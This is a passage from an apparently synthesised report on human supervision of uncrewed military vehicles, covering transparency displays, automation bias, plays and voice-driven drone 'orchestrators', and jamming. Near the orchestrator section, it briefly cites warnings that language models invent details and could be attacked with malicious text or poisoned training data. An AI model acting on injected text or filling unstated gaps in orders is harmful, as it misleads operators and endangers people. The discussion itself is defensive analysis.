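> After two weeks' training, soldiers who did not help develop the system each supervise a quadcopter, a ground robot and a boat for forty minutes while answering a radio. Without warning, testers cut off positioning for two vehicles at once and later remove one vehicle from the mission. Testers also pause the exercise unannounced and blank the screen, and nine in ten soldiers can then state what each vehicle is doing and which needs help first.

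The figures of two weeks, forty minutes and nine in ten are arbitrary, and an armed force would have to defend its own choices. The other conditions address weaknesses in the evidence. Outside operators replace the developers who commanded the OFFSET swarm, simultaneous failures remove the assumption that machines need attention one at a time, and the blank screen tests awareness separately from output.

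The standard would also have to define what counts as one machine. Otherwise, a maker could describe a hundred drones on eight tasks as a hundred supervised machines, even if the operator could not pick out one faulty drone among them. The standard would need to count the people who change batteries, relay messages or recover vehicles, because a system that replaces four operators with one operator and three assistants still needs four people.

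A standard should also keep some of the operator's time free. The basic formula fills every second, which leaves a soldier no time to notice children on the bank. If a standard capped the machines' share at half, the FleetScape timings would permit five drones rather than ten. No experiment described here establishes that half is the right share, but the licensed pilot did call five drones comfortable.

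Without a common test, vendors could base their answers to NAVAIR's question about operator numbers on very different evidence. One might use a calm trial with its own engineers and another an exercise under jamming with new recruits, and the second vendor, though more honest, would look worse. Even a fair result would apply only to the vehicles, software, interface and mission in the test. A software update that changed how often the quadcopter prompted the operator for help would change its neglect time, and the armed force would have to repeat the test.

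## Showing the operator what the machine is doing and why

An operator who turns to a machine must first work out what it is doing, and the capacity formula includes the time this takes. A good display shortens this step and helps the operator judge whether the machine's plan is sound. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, calls this quality transparency and defines it as how well an interface lets an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

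Transparency helps the operator only if it comes while they can still act. A log that engineers use to work out a week later why the quadcopter flew home may help an investigator, but it can't help the soldier at the river decide whether to intervene.

Showing the operator more data does not necessarily make the machine more transparent. A soldier who sees an accurate battery reading of 14.6 volts still may not know whether the drone can cross to the west bank and return. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes simulated convoys in which software suggested route changes. Short text explanations made operators less likely to follow bad suggestions, but superfluous information worsened their performance.

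### Status, reasons and forecasts

Chen and colleagues based their model on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what the operator knows. The levels in their model describe what the interface provides. The table applies the model to the quadcopter, with invented details.

| Level | What the operator learns | What the quadcopter's display might show | Raw data that would not be enough |
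|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Status | What the machine is doing and plans to do | Searching the east bank, half finished, west bank next | A mode number and coordinates |
| 2. Reasons | Why, and within what limits | East bank first because it is closer; one strip left out because the road is off limits | The full list of waypoints |
| 3. Forecast | What is likely to happen, and how uncertain that is | Enough power for between a third and two thirds of the west bank, depending on the wind | Battery voltage and wind speed |

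In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not think transparency has to work that way. In an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result. If a boat is about to turn and will probably hit a pier, the operator can stop it first and find out the reason later.

Designers can show much of this without text. In one prototype described by Chen and colleagues, a dashed line marks a proposed route and becomes solid once the operator confirms it. In another design, a grid of blocks represents fuel, and blocks turn red if a new plan would take the fuel below the level set for refuelling. A display for a robot that accompanies an infantry squad uses map icons to mark hazards, such as rough ground that might overheat the robot. It also has icons for missing information, such as the strength of the radio signal ahead.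 These icons are especially useful because an operator can't easily guess what information a robot lacks.

An operator can miss the right information even when it is on the display, as Xu and colleagues found when their pilots supervised larger fleets.

### Experiments with good and bad advice

Most of the experiments test whether transparency helps people judge advice. Software recommends a vehicle or a plan, sometimes wrongly, and the participant accepts or rejects the recommendation. Researchers call accepting bad advice "misuse" and rejecting good advice "disuse".

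Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran an early test of the Army model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants defended a simulated base with air, ground and sea vehicles, choosing between two plans in each of 24 scenarios. The software recommended plan A, which was right 63 per cent of the time. Participants saw only the status level in eight scenarios, status and reasons in another eight, and all three levels in the rest. Both misuse and disuse fell when the display included reasons.

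A group at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of similar experiments, with advice from Australian defence scientists. Participants choose one of two vehicles for a mission by comparing their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, while allowing for conditions such as rain. A basic display shows how much each factor matters. A fuller one adds graphs of how the software calculated each vehicle's scores, including any mistakes it made.

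In the version reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each, using software that was right on 75 per cent of missions. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments, with software that was right 80 per cent of the time, and pools the results of six experiments by the group. The table compares the fuller displays with the most basic one in each experiment.

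| Experiment | Accepting good advice | Rejecting bad advice | Time and workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Better | Better | No worse | Higher with all three levels |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024, 131 students | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% (no significant change) | Faster, lower workload | Higher |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, 73 students | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change in time | Not compared |
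| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, 88 students | Better | No significant change | Faster, no significant change in workload | No significant change |
| Six Australian experiments pooled | Better | No significant change | Faster, lower workload | Higher |

In the Australian results, the fuller display reduced disuse of good advice but not misuse of bad advice. In the 2024 experiment, the software gave 25 bad recommendations in every 100 missions, and students accepted about seven of them with either display. With the fuller display, they accepted about four more of the 75 good ones. In practice missions without any advice, the same students had chosen the right vehicle 83 per cent of the time, about as often as they later did with advice and the basic display. The advice may therefore have added little until they could see the reasons for it.

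The software's error rate may explain why only Mercado's participants became better at rejecting bad advice. Plan A was wrong in 37 per cent of their scenarios, so they had more reason to check it. An earlier Australian experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, supports this explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency helped its participants reject bad advice when the software was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Adella Bhaskara and others in which more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. If armed forces buy software that is right far more than 80 per cent of the time, operators may be even less likely to catch its rare mistakes, however well the display shows them.

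### Displaying uncertainty

Researchers disagree most about whether to show how uncertain the software's forecasts are. Barnes and colleagues describe a follow-up to Mercado's experiment in which Kimberly Stowers and others tested uncertainty separately from the rest of the forecast. Showing it improved participants' decisions, especially their rejection of bad plans, but did not significantly raise their trust. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface based on the same model, performance rose when the display showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. A buyer who chose the display that operators liked best might therefore pick the one that led to worse decisions.

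Other experiments found no benefit from showing uncertainty. With the Army's squad robot, forecasts improved awareness and trust, but adding uncertainty brought no further advantage. In the 2024 Australian experiment, about half of the students saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that "highly confident" advice was right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60 per cent, but they did no better overall than students without labels. They accepted more of the good advice when it was labelled "highly confident", but rejected only 64 per cent of the bad advice, compared with 74 per cent when the label was "somewhat confident".

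In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task of avoiding collisions between ships. But participants followed the software's advice more often and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it used.

Part of the conflict may come from treating two kinds of information as one. In the experiments by Mercado and Stowers, the display showed what in particular was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The Australian labels gave only the software's overall confidence. A soldier knows where to look if told that the quadcopter can't see under the trees, but a confidence rating of 60 per cent is only a reason to be wary. This can't be the whole explanation, because Barnes and colleagues found it unclear whether showing uncertainty helped at all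 with the squad robot.

The format of a probability matters too. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but as odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, along with training in how to read forecasts. They also recommend expressing forecasts as chances of success, because people take more risks when the same odds appear as losses. That advice is questionable for an armed drone, because an operator deciding whether to approve an attack should probably see the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle.

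### Automation bias and ignored advice

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It produces errors of omission, when the operator misses a problem because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, when the operator follows advice despite signs that it is wrong. Both matter in weapons with automatic modes, such as the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

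Operators can also trust a machine too little, often because of false alarms. If a ground robot stops five times for a ditch that turns out to be a shadow, the soldier may override it the sixth time, when the ditch is real. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat more trust as the goal of transparency. Trust should fall when the display reveals that the software is unreliable, so a vendor cannot show that a new screen is better by reporting only that soldiers trusted it more.

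A display, including one with confidence labels, can lead operators to trust a machine too much or too little. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study in which pilots received advice from software about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the software's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

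A recommendation can also discourage checking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students the vehicle-choosing task both with and without recommendations. The recommended vehicle appeared larger and had a yellow outline. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at recognizing whether the supporting information was accurate (94 per cent against 93), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85 per cent against 89). Removing recommendations would therefore worsen operators' choices more than it improved their checking. Extra information seemed to improve students' choices only when a recommendation came with it, but this difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

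The Australian display may have made the software's mistakes hard to catch. When the software overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and a student had to compare the graph with the map to notice. A better display might list the conditions the software had not taken into account, but the experiments did not test this.

Letting operators ask for more information did not solve the problem either. In the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, giving students the option to switch to the fuller display did not improve their decisions. They switched on only 41 per cent of missions, even though there was no wait, and about a fifth of them never did. They chose the fuller display more often for missions that looked difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more money.

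### Students at a desk and soldiers in combat

The Australian experiments measure small effects well because every participant makes many similar decisions under controlled conditions, but that control also makes them unlike combat. The students' average age was about 20 to 25, and they trained for an hour or less. They could lose at most part of an A$30 bonus. In the 2025 experiments they were still improving when the sessions ended, so experienced operators might use the displays differently.

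After every mission, the students learned whether the software had been right. A soldier may never find out whether the rejected route was safer, so has less chance to learn when to trust the software. The students also had no other duties and no enemy trying to mislead the software. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has not stopped other tasks or severe time pressure from harming people's decisions.

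The task leaves out much of what supervision involves. Students chose a vehicle and moved on to the next mission, so they never had to notice that a vehicle already at work had changed mode. The results are therefore stronger evidence about planning screens than about the screen the soldier watches during the river search.

Studies of machines in action have other weaknesses. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), paid online workers and seven people with drone experience watched videos of drones that explained their decisions. The researchers paused the videos to test viewers' awareness. This method can show whether viewers understand an explanation, but not whether they would act on it in time.

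The software in the Australian task was also unusually easy to explain, because it added and subtracted a few numbers and the graph showed those sums. In the base-defence system that the US armed services developed jointly, the operator could compare the options' fuel use and travel time but could not see how the software had generated the options. A display may give a plausible reason for such an option that does not reflect the calculation behind it, and an operator cannot easily tell when this happens.

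### Fixing the content and leaving the appearance free

The three-level model suggests one possible standard, which would specify what the operator must be able to learn about each machine and let makers decide how to show it. Two US Marine Corps majors, Fout and Ploski (2018), divided the problem similarly in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*. They asked what information a small unit with robots must exchange with higher levels of command, and treated the principles for designing the unit's interfaces as a separate question.

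The same content can be used on different machines more easily than the same layout, because screens vary so much in size. Makers also have good reason to keep experimenting with appearance. In the study by Gegoff and colleagues, the fullest display used simple symbols to show how the software had reached its scores. Participants using it made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 19.9 seconds for a display that contained less. A rule limiting the amount of information would have excluded the fullest display.

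For the soldier at the river, such a standard might require each machine's display to show its current and next actions, the main reason for its plan, the expected result with a range, and any important information the software lacks. This would be a function standard, and it would make the US directive's requirement for transparent feedback more specific. A tester could check each item on any manufacturer's display.

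Complete freedom over appearance would still create a risk of confusion. Chen and colleagues' own report describes one design in which a larger icon means a vehicle will arrive sooner, another in which it means the vehicle suits the task better, and a third in which a smaller icon means more uncertainty. An operator who moved between them could think a small icon meant a late arrival when it meant an uncertain forecast. A standard should therefore fix a few visual codes, at least for uncertainty and warnings.

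The main objection is that no single list of content suits every situation. A planner with ten minutes can compare reasons and forecasts, while a soldier whose boat is about to hit a pier needs to see an action and its result. Showing uncertainty helped in the base-defence task but not clearly with the squad robot. Pharmer and colleagues improved performance by explaining the software before the task began, so an armed force with a longer training course might need less explanation on the screen.

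Some researchers want the display to adapt to the operator. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes varying transparency according to the operator's trust and workload. In its experiment, a robot advised people on whether to wear armour before entering a building. The simplest display gave the advice and reported whether gunmen were present, while the fullest also included seven thermal images from inside. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes a similar approach for autonomous ships, in which software estimates the operator's state and decides what to explain and when.

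Adaptation could reduce clutter but also create a new form of mode confusion. A soldier who sees no warning about uncertainty would not know whether the forecast is reliable or the software has hidden the warning to reduce workload. The objection is a good reason not to require every reason and forecast on every screen, but a weaker one for leaving the content entirely to the maker, because on almost every task the soldier needs to know each machine's current action, its next action and any serious gaps in its information. A standard could require those three items to stay visible and let each armed force decide how much more to show by default. That default should be tested separately, since many of the Australian students never asked to see more.

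## Giving orders through menus, pre-set plays and plain language

An operator can give orders to the machines in several ways. Suppose the soldier at the river wants both banks searched as far as the weir. With menus, the soldier picks the quadcopter, places waypoints along the east bank, sets the height, speed and camera angle, and then starts again with the next machine. With a "play", the soldier chooses "search area" from a list and draws a box on the map, and the software works out the rest. With controls like those of a strategy game, the soldier selects several machines and taps a destination. With plain language, the soldier says, "Search both banks up to the weir and tell me if you find anyone."

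| Way of giving orders | What the soldier specifies | What the software decides | How the soldier notices an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus | The vehicle, its route and every option | How to steer between the points | A wrong value is on the settings page or the map, if the soldier looks |
| Plays | The play, the place and any unusual limits | Which vehicles go, by what routes and when | The proposed plan looks wrong on the map |
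| Select and command | Which machines, and one simple command each time | The path and the spacing between machines | The wrong icons light up, or the machines set off the wrong way |
| Plain language | The aim, and whatever limits come to mind | What the words mean, and everything left out | The software shows its interpretation, or a machine does something odd |

Menus are slow, as the Gray Eagle crews found with their 93-step data link, but they have two advantages. A mistake usually affects one setting on one vehicle, and the menu shows the soldier what the machine can do. A soldier who gives orders by voice has to remember which ones the software accepts or find out by trying.

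### Calling a play

The engineer Christopher Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman took the idea of a Playbook from team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know their parts and adapt them to what the other team does. For machines, a play is a template with blanks. "Search area" might consist of travelling to the area, searching it, reporting finds and returning, with blanks for the area, the vehicles, the search pattern and the finishing time. The soldier can fill in nearly all the blanks when the details matter, or leave most of them to the software when time is short.

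Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested pre-set plays in 2005 with a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants directed up to eight robots with plays, waypoints or both, and the team concluded that the flexible interface, which offered both, improved performance. This is plausible, because a play saves time when it fits the situation and waypoints help when it doesn't. However, a simulated game is very different from combat, and the robots were all alike.

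IMPACT, the US armed services' joint base-defence system, was a more realistic test. The operator called a play, the software proposed vehicles and routes, and the operator accepted or changed the proposal. In a simulation reported by the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2017, participants performed better with IMPACT than with a simpler baseline system, and they preferred IMPACT. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the plays and how much from the software's proposals.

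Plays are attractive for a standard because they have names. Armed forces could agree that "search area" always has the same blanks and always ends with the vehicle in the same state, and leave makers to design the menu. Without such an agreement, a shared name could badly mislead a soldier, because one maker's quadcopter might fly home after a search while another's hovers until its battery runs low. Plays also cover only what their designers foresaw. If nobody wrote one for children on the bank, the soldier has to fall back on a stop command or waypoints.

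### Selecting machines as in a game

Strategy games such as *StarCraft II* let a player direct dozens of units by selecting some, giving a command, watching, and selecting again. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, describe an Android program they built on this pattern in 2014. The operator taps drones on a map, then taps a destination or one of six buttons, including "hover", "land" and "emergency". They argue that the pattern has lasted, because operators of current commercial drones and battlefield consoles also select units before commanding them.

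Their early prototype also shows how controlling drones differs from playing a game. Drones sent to one waypoint would converge on the same coordinates and collide, so the program gave each a small random offset. It could not detect crashes and left a fallen drone on the map at its last reported position, so a soldier might count a wreck among the machines available for the search. Unlike a game, which always has the exact position of every unit, a control station has only the data it receives by radio. Krishnan and Ting note that small units in recent wars typically assign one operator to each drone during sustained operations, so a familiar way of giving commands has not yet removed the workload.

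Game-style control still requires a screen and a free hand. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* explains that speech is appealing because most people talk faster than they type, and troops want to keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. But battlefield noise and stress make speech harder to recognize.

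The US armed forces have worked on the problem for years. Strachan's *Team Players* describes an Army system called JUDI, which held two-way conversations with soldiers and used statistical methods to infer what they wanted. The Naval Research Laboratory has studied accents and dialects, and has combined speech with gestures, touch and visual displays. Sound is poorly suited to conversation underwater, so researchers have developed hand signals that divers use to tell a robot to move, survey or hold station. Gestures suit a short list of commands like these, but they would be a clumsy way to explain that the robot should avoid the road until dark. The robot also has to be able to see the soldier's hands.

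### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon now wants soldiers to command drones by speaking in ordinary sentences. Its previous large drone programme, Replicator, set out to buy thousands of small drones quickly but missed a delivery goal in August 2025, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. A 2026 opinion article in Defense One argues that Replicator's most critical failure may have been that it did not obtain software that could command large groups of different drones.

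On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), opened a contest for that software, with up to $100 million in awards. The DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes an orchestrator that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine actions. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the DAWG, wanted people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also said the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

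The launch notice and press reports of DIU's guidance to companies give these requirements:

- The product is software only. It has to work with existing vehicles and require little modification to them, NextGen Defense reports.
- It has to understand common military commands, such as placing five craft "in echelon left", a diagonal formation.
- It has to coordinate the whole fleet within limits that the operator sets.
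- It has to work with an intermittent link, and may eventually have to run without access to the cloud.
- It has to show operators realistically whether they can reach their machines and what the machines will do by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control".

The last item is the most useful to the soldier at the river. Few of the message standards or common controllers came with a requirement that addresses operator error so directly. But like the duties in the US weapons directive, it requires a function without setting a performance threshold. The launch notice gives no error rate or time limit that a winner must meet.

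Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being told. DIU divided the work into "sprints" of increasing difficulty and planned to drop any company that failed one. Companies that did well could move directly to contracts to equip the forces. This arrangement rewards working software over good proposals, but the fast schedule leaves little time to recruit outside operators and find out what they misunderstand.

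Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the contest would run in five phases over six months, starting with software alone and moving on to live vehicles. Later phases would add "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally cover missions from "launch to termination". The contest is therefore partly about weapons, although its public description is mostly about coordination.

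The Pentagon did not announce which companies it had selected, and most of what is known about them comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. They said that only a handful were chosen, including SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, which were expected to work on the whole project. OpenAI took a smaller part, as a partner of two selected companies, one of which was Applied Intuition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' words into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority.

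Google's proposal also succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

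On 19 November, the Department of War reported progress in the contest, which had begun ten months earlier and was meant to last six. A Navy SEAL on the programme said the team was building capabilities that cut operators' workload. The announcement, which Newsroom America relayed, included no workload measurements and did not identify a winner. The department said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete. Until then, nobody outside the programme can tell how often the orchestrators misunderstood an order and whether operators noticed the errors.

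Videos can't substitute for those results. In the Pentagon's "Swarm Forge" experiment, five days before the contest opened, one drone led three others in striking three simulated tanks. Auterion told Breaking Defense that one person designated the targets and left the details to the software. Another company, Scout AI, has released footage of its orchestrator, Fury. NextGen Defense reports that after confirming a person's orders, Fury moved ground vehicles into hiding and launched drones from them, one of which attacked the target while another watched. Both demonstrations show that software can coordinate such an attack, but neither includes the number of attempts.

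### One spoken order, step by step

One of DIU's sample orders, which fits the river example, tells the vehicles to "hold position", save power and await new instructions unless a threat comes over a boundary called Line Bravo. Suppose Line Bravo runs along the west bank and the soldier says this aloud while all three machines are working. The table shows one way an orchestrator could translate the order, though real products may combine or reorder the steps.

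| Step | What the software does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognize the words | Turns speech into text | Mishearing: wind drowns the exception, and the shorter order still makes sense |
| 2. Find who should obey | Applies the order to all three machines, because the soldier named none | Ambiguity: the soldier meant only the boat |
| 3. Identify places and things | Finds Line Bravo on the map and decides what counts as a threat | Invented detail: the map has no Line Bravo, so the software draws one |
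| 4. Choose the actions | Picks a way for each machine to hold | Ambiguity: hovering keeps the drone in place, but landing would save more power |
| 5. Complete the exception | Decides what happens when a threat crosses | Invented detail: the soldier never said whether to report the threat or follow it |
| 6. Add limits | Sets a battery reserve and a distance the boat may drift | Unstated limit: the soldier takes it for granted that nothing will land near the children |
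| 7. Send the messages | Converts each task into the format of the vehicle | A maker's own software carries out "hold" in an unexpected way |

The result might be these four tasks:

- Quadcopter: hover at the present position and height, camera facing Line Bravo; fly home when the battery falls to 30 per cent.
- Ground robot: halt, switch off the drive motors, keep the camera on.
- Boat: stay within ten metres of the present position at the lowest engine power.
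- All three: if a person carrying a weapon crosses Line Bravo, alert the soldier and keep holding.

This plan is sensible, but the soldier specified surprisingly little of it. The software chose the 30 per cent, the ten metres, the weapon as the sign of a threat and the decision only to raise an alert. Another orchestrator could land the quadcopter to save its battery, leaving nothing to watch the line from above.

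Strachan warns that language models, the software behind chatbots, tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing could change the meaning of an order. A human subordinate would fill in gaps too, but would draw on training and experience largely shared with the soldier giving the order. Strachan adds that an enemy might attack the model by feeding it malicious text or corrupting its training data.

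Designers can stop some of these errors automatically. Krishnan and Ting propose limiting the language model to a short fixed list of commands and having other software check each command against the selected drones and the map. The model could then not send a drone a nonexistent command, and a reference to a missing Line Bravo should fail the check. But the check will still pass a valid command that the soldier did not intend. For example, "land" is on the list and is a legitimate way to save power, so it would pass even if the soldier did not want the drones to land.

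Defence officials told Manson that generative AI in the Pentagon contest should be limited to translation and should not control how drones behave, and OpenAI's reported role fits that limit. The distinction works for aiming a weapon or steering round a tree, which separate software can handle. It is much less clear in steps 4 to 6, where choosing between hovering and landing both translates the order and decides how the drone behaves. A rule limiting the model to translation would need to specify which missing details the model may fill in, which ones a fixed default fills, and when the model must request clarification.

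### Reading the order back

Soldiers and pilots already repeat important radio messages so that the sender can catch mistakes. An orchestrator can repeat the soldier's words or its interpretation of them. Repeating the words reveals mishearing at step 1 but not errors in the later steps, because the software can repeat an order perfectly and still land the drone. Only a read-back of the interpretation, such as the four tasks above, gives the soldier a chance to object to those later errors.

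At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the order takes six seconds to say, and the read-back of its four tasks, at about 65 words, takes 26 seconds to hear. In the capacity example, 26 seconds of listening at the end of every visit would cut the number of drones one soldier can handle from five to two. With a five-second summary instead, the soldier could handle four.

A map can shorten the check. It could show the soldier three machines in place, a shaded line where the software has placed Line Bravo, and the words "alert only". But the soldier would then need a screen again, which spoken orders were supposed to avoid, and would have to know what the shading means.

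People also stop reading confirmation requests when they approve them routinely. Krishnan and Ting place an inspection point after each of their three AI layers. The first layer interprets the operator's words, the second finds the object in the video, and the third gives each drone its own position. An order for several drones to follow a red car could therefore need three approvals. Separate checks would help the operator see whether the software had misunderstood the words or picked the wrong car, but a soldier under fire may press "accept" three times without reading.

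The amount of checking should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do. A stop order should take effect at once, with the report afterwards, because a mistaken halt usually does less harm than a late one, provided the machine has a safe way of halting. A search could start while the soldier looks over the plan. An attack should wait until the soldier approves the interpreted order, including the target and the limits, except perhaps where seconds decide whether a ship survives. An orchestrator could also prompt the soldier to clarify only the most uncertain detail, for instance, "Hover or land?" That takes about a second, but it works only if the software detects that the order was ambiguous.

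### Language models that direct robots

Researchers began using large language models to plan robots' actions around 2022. Google's SayCan paired a model with a check on what a household robot could feasibly do, and later systems had the model write the control program itself. Two systems for underwater vehicles, Word2Wave and OceanChat, turn spoken or written instructions into mission plans. In tests by Word2Wave's developers at the University of Florida, participants programmed missions in less than a tenth of the time they needed with traditional interfaces. However, a mission plan written before a dive is easier to check than an order given during a fight.

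Carrying out a request in a changing place is harder. In October 2025, the company Andon Labs published *Butter-Bench*, in which language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through the parts of a simple household errand, delivering butter. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks on average, while people completed 95 per cent. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 40 per cent is a poor guide to what an orchestrator can do now. The test is still a useful template for evaluating one, because it measured the robot's success in the real world and compared the models with people controlling the same robot.

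A success rate for a mixed military group would need more detail than a single percentage. Suppose an orchestrator carries out 95 of 100 orders as intended. If it asks for clarification on the other five, the soldier loses a little time. If it carries out those five wrongly without asking, the soldier has to catch each error from the display, and the experiments on automated advice suggest that people often fail to do so. The Pentagon's results would be much more informative if they counted requests for clarification separately from wrong actions, and showed how often operators caught the wrong actions.

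Krishnan and Ting offer a design without test results, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. The layers run one after another, which adds delay, and a mistake in one is passed to the next. A small model on the operator's phone would handle simple orders when the connection is poor, while a larger one in the cloud would handle complex plans. The same sentence could then produce different plans depending on signal strength, and the soldier might not know which model had interpreted it.

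### Whether an orchestrator makes a common screen unnecessary

If soldiers can talk to every machine in plain English, there may be less reason to standardize where the buttons go. An orchestrator can hide the differences between makers' menus, so a new drone needs a software connection instead of a new training course. Spoken orders also have no layout to standardize. A force that adopted one orchestrator for everything would have a single way of giving orders without any general presentation standard, as it would with any common controller.

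DIU expects to make several awards, however, so the armed forces could end up with several orchestrators. Soldiers who moved between them would still have to cope with differences between systems. These would be harder to see than differences between menus, because soldiers would give each orchestrator the same words but each could interpret them differently. Even a single product could change its interpretation after an update to the model.

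Shared definitions would solve much of this. Formations such as "echelon left" already have them, and armed forces could define "hold", "search" and "stop" too, including a default for every detail the speaker leaves out. These definitions could conveniently be written as plays. AI Spectrum India, a minor trade site, reports that DIU wants orchestrators to convert speech into a universal command format and to choose actions from "platform playbooks". If so, the language model would identify the play the soldier wants and fill in its blanks, and the tested play would determine everything else. The read-back could then be very short, because "Hold, all three, alert only" would have a single meaning that the soldier had learned in training.

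The machines' replies need to be standardized too. Better voice input alone cannot meet Donovan's demand that the human should always understand what the system is doing. For every order, the soldier needs to know whether the software has interpreted it correctly, and whether each machine has received it and is now carrying it out. An orchestrator that displays "done" when it has only sent the messages has the same fault as the button that turns green too early. A standard could set a few words or symbols for these stages and leave the rest of the screen to the manufacturer.

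The orchestrator can fail, noise can drown out speech, or the link can drop and leave the larger model out of reach. Krishnan and Ting handle this by building the AI on top of their 2014 controls, so that an operator can always go back to tapping the map. They rightly call the older method the default and not "a reluctant fallback". If an army instead falls back on each maker's own controller, a soldier who has spent months talking to the machines and hardly using their menus must suddenly operate three unfamiliar devices.

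So an orchestrator makes it less important to standardize menus that soldiers will rarely open, and more important to standardize the few controls they will need when speech fails. At the river, those would include controls for selecting a machine, checking whether it still follows orders, and stopping it. A soldier who directs thirty drones by voice cannot take over all thirty by hand, so the force would also have to decide beforehand what the others do while the soldier controls one.

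## Jammed, delayed and lost communication

Spoken orders, pre-set plays and stop buttons all depend on messages getting through. An enemy will try to prevent this, and each method misleads the operator in a different way.

### What interference does to the exchange

Jamming covers a radio signal with noise. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret, interviewed in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), compares a drone's radio link to a song. To jam the link, his unit can play something louder, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't pick out the words.

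A link runs in two directions, and jamming may break only one. A jammer close to the quadcopter can drown out the soldier's commands while the quadcopter's video still reaches the soldier. Because the screen looks normal, the soldier discovers the fault only after pressing "stop" and getting no response.

| Interference | Soldier's orders | Machine's reports | What the soldier may wrongly believe |
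|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming near the machine | Do not arrive | May still arrive | The picture is live, so the machine will obey |
| Jamming near the soldier | May still arrive | Do not arrive | The machine can't receive a stop order |
| Jamming of satellite navigation | Arrive | Arrive with a poor position or none | The machine can still find a point on the map |
| False navigation signals | Arrive | Arrive with a wrong position | The machine is where the map shows it |
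| Delay | Arrive late | Arrive late | The last order failed and needs repeating |
| Deliberate radio silence | Rare or none | Rare or none | A machine that has crashed is only keeping quiet |

False navigation signals are especially hard to notice because nothing freezes. An enemy can also send false commands. For a time, Secret's unit exploited a command that tells a drone to reconnect to its operator. A drone that received it would disconnect, fail to reconnect and fall. On the operator's screen, this could easily look like a fault in the drone.

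Forces keep radio silence because transmissions can reveal where a machine or its operator is. Scheduled reports make the silence easier to interpret. If an uncrewed boat misses a report due at ten past the hour, its operator has more reason to worry than if the screen were blank when no report was due.

Delay causes trouble even when every message arrives. The human-factors researcher Hobbs writes in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that an order from a nearby ground antenna takes about 100 milliseconds to reach an aircraft, mostly because of signal processing. The response takes about as long to come back. A round trip by satellite can take a second or more, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels at least 15 metres. Delays of less than 100 milliseconds can impair tracking tasks, so hand steering suffers first. One pilot whose aircraft had a stuck throttle didn't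 notice that it had failed to level off until it was 300 feet too high, and blamed the delay and the lack of any engine sound or sense of motion.

### A position ninety seconds old

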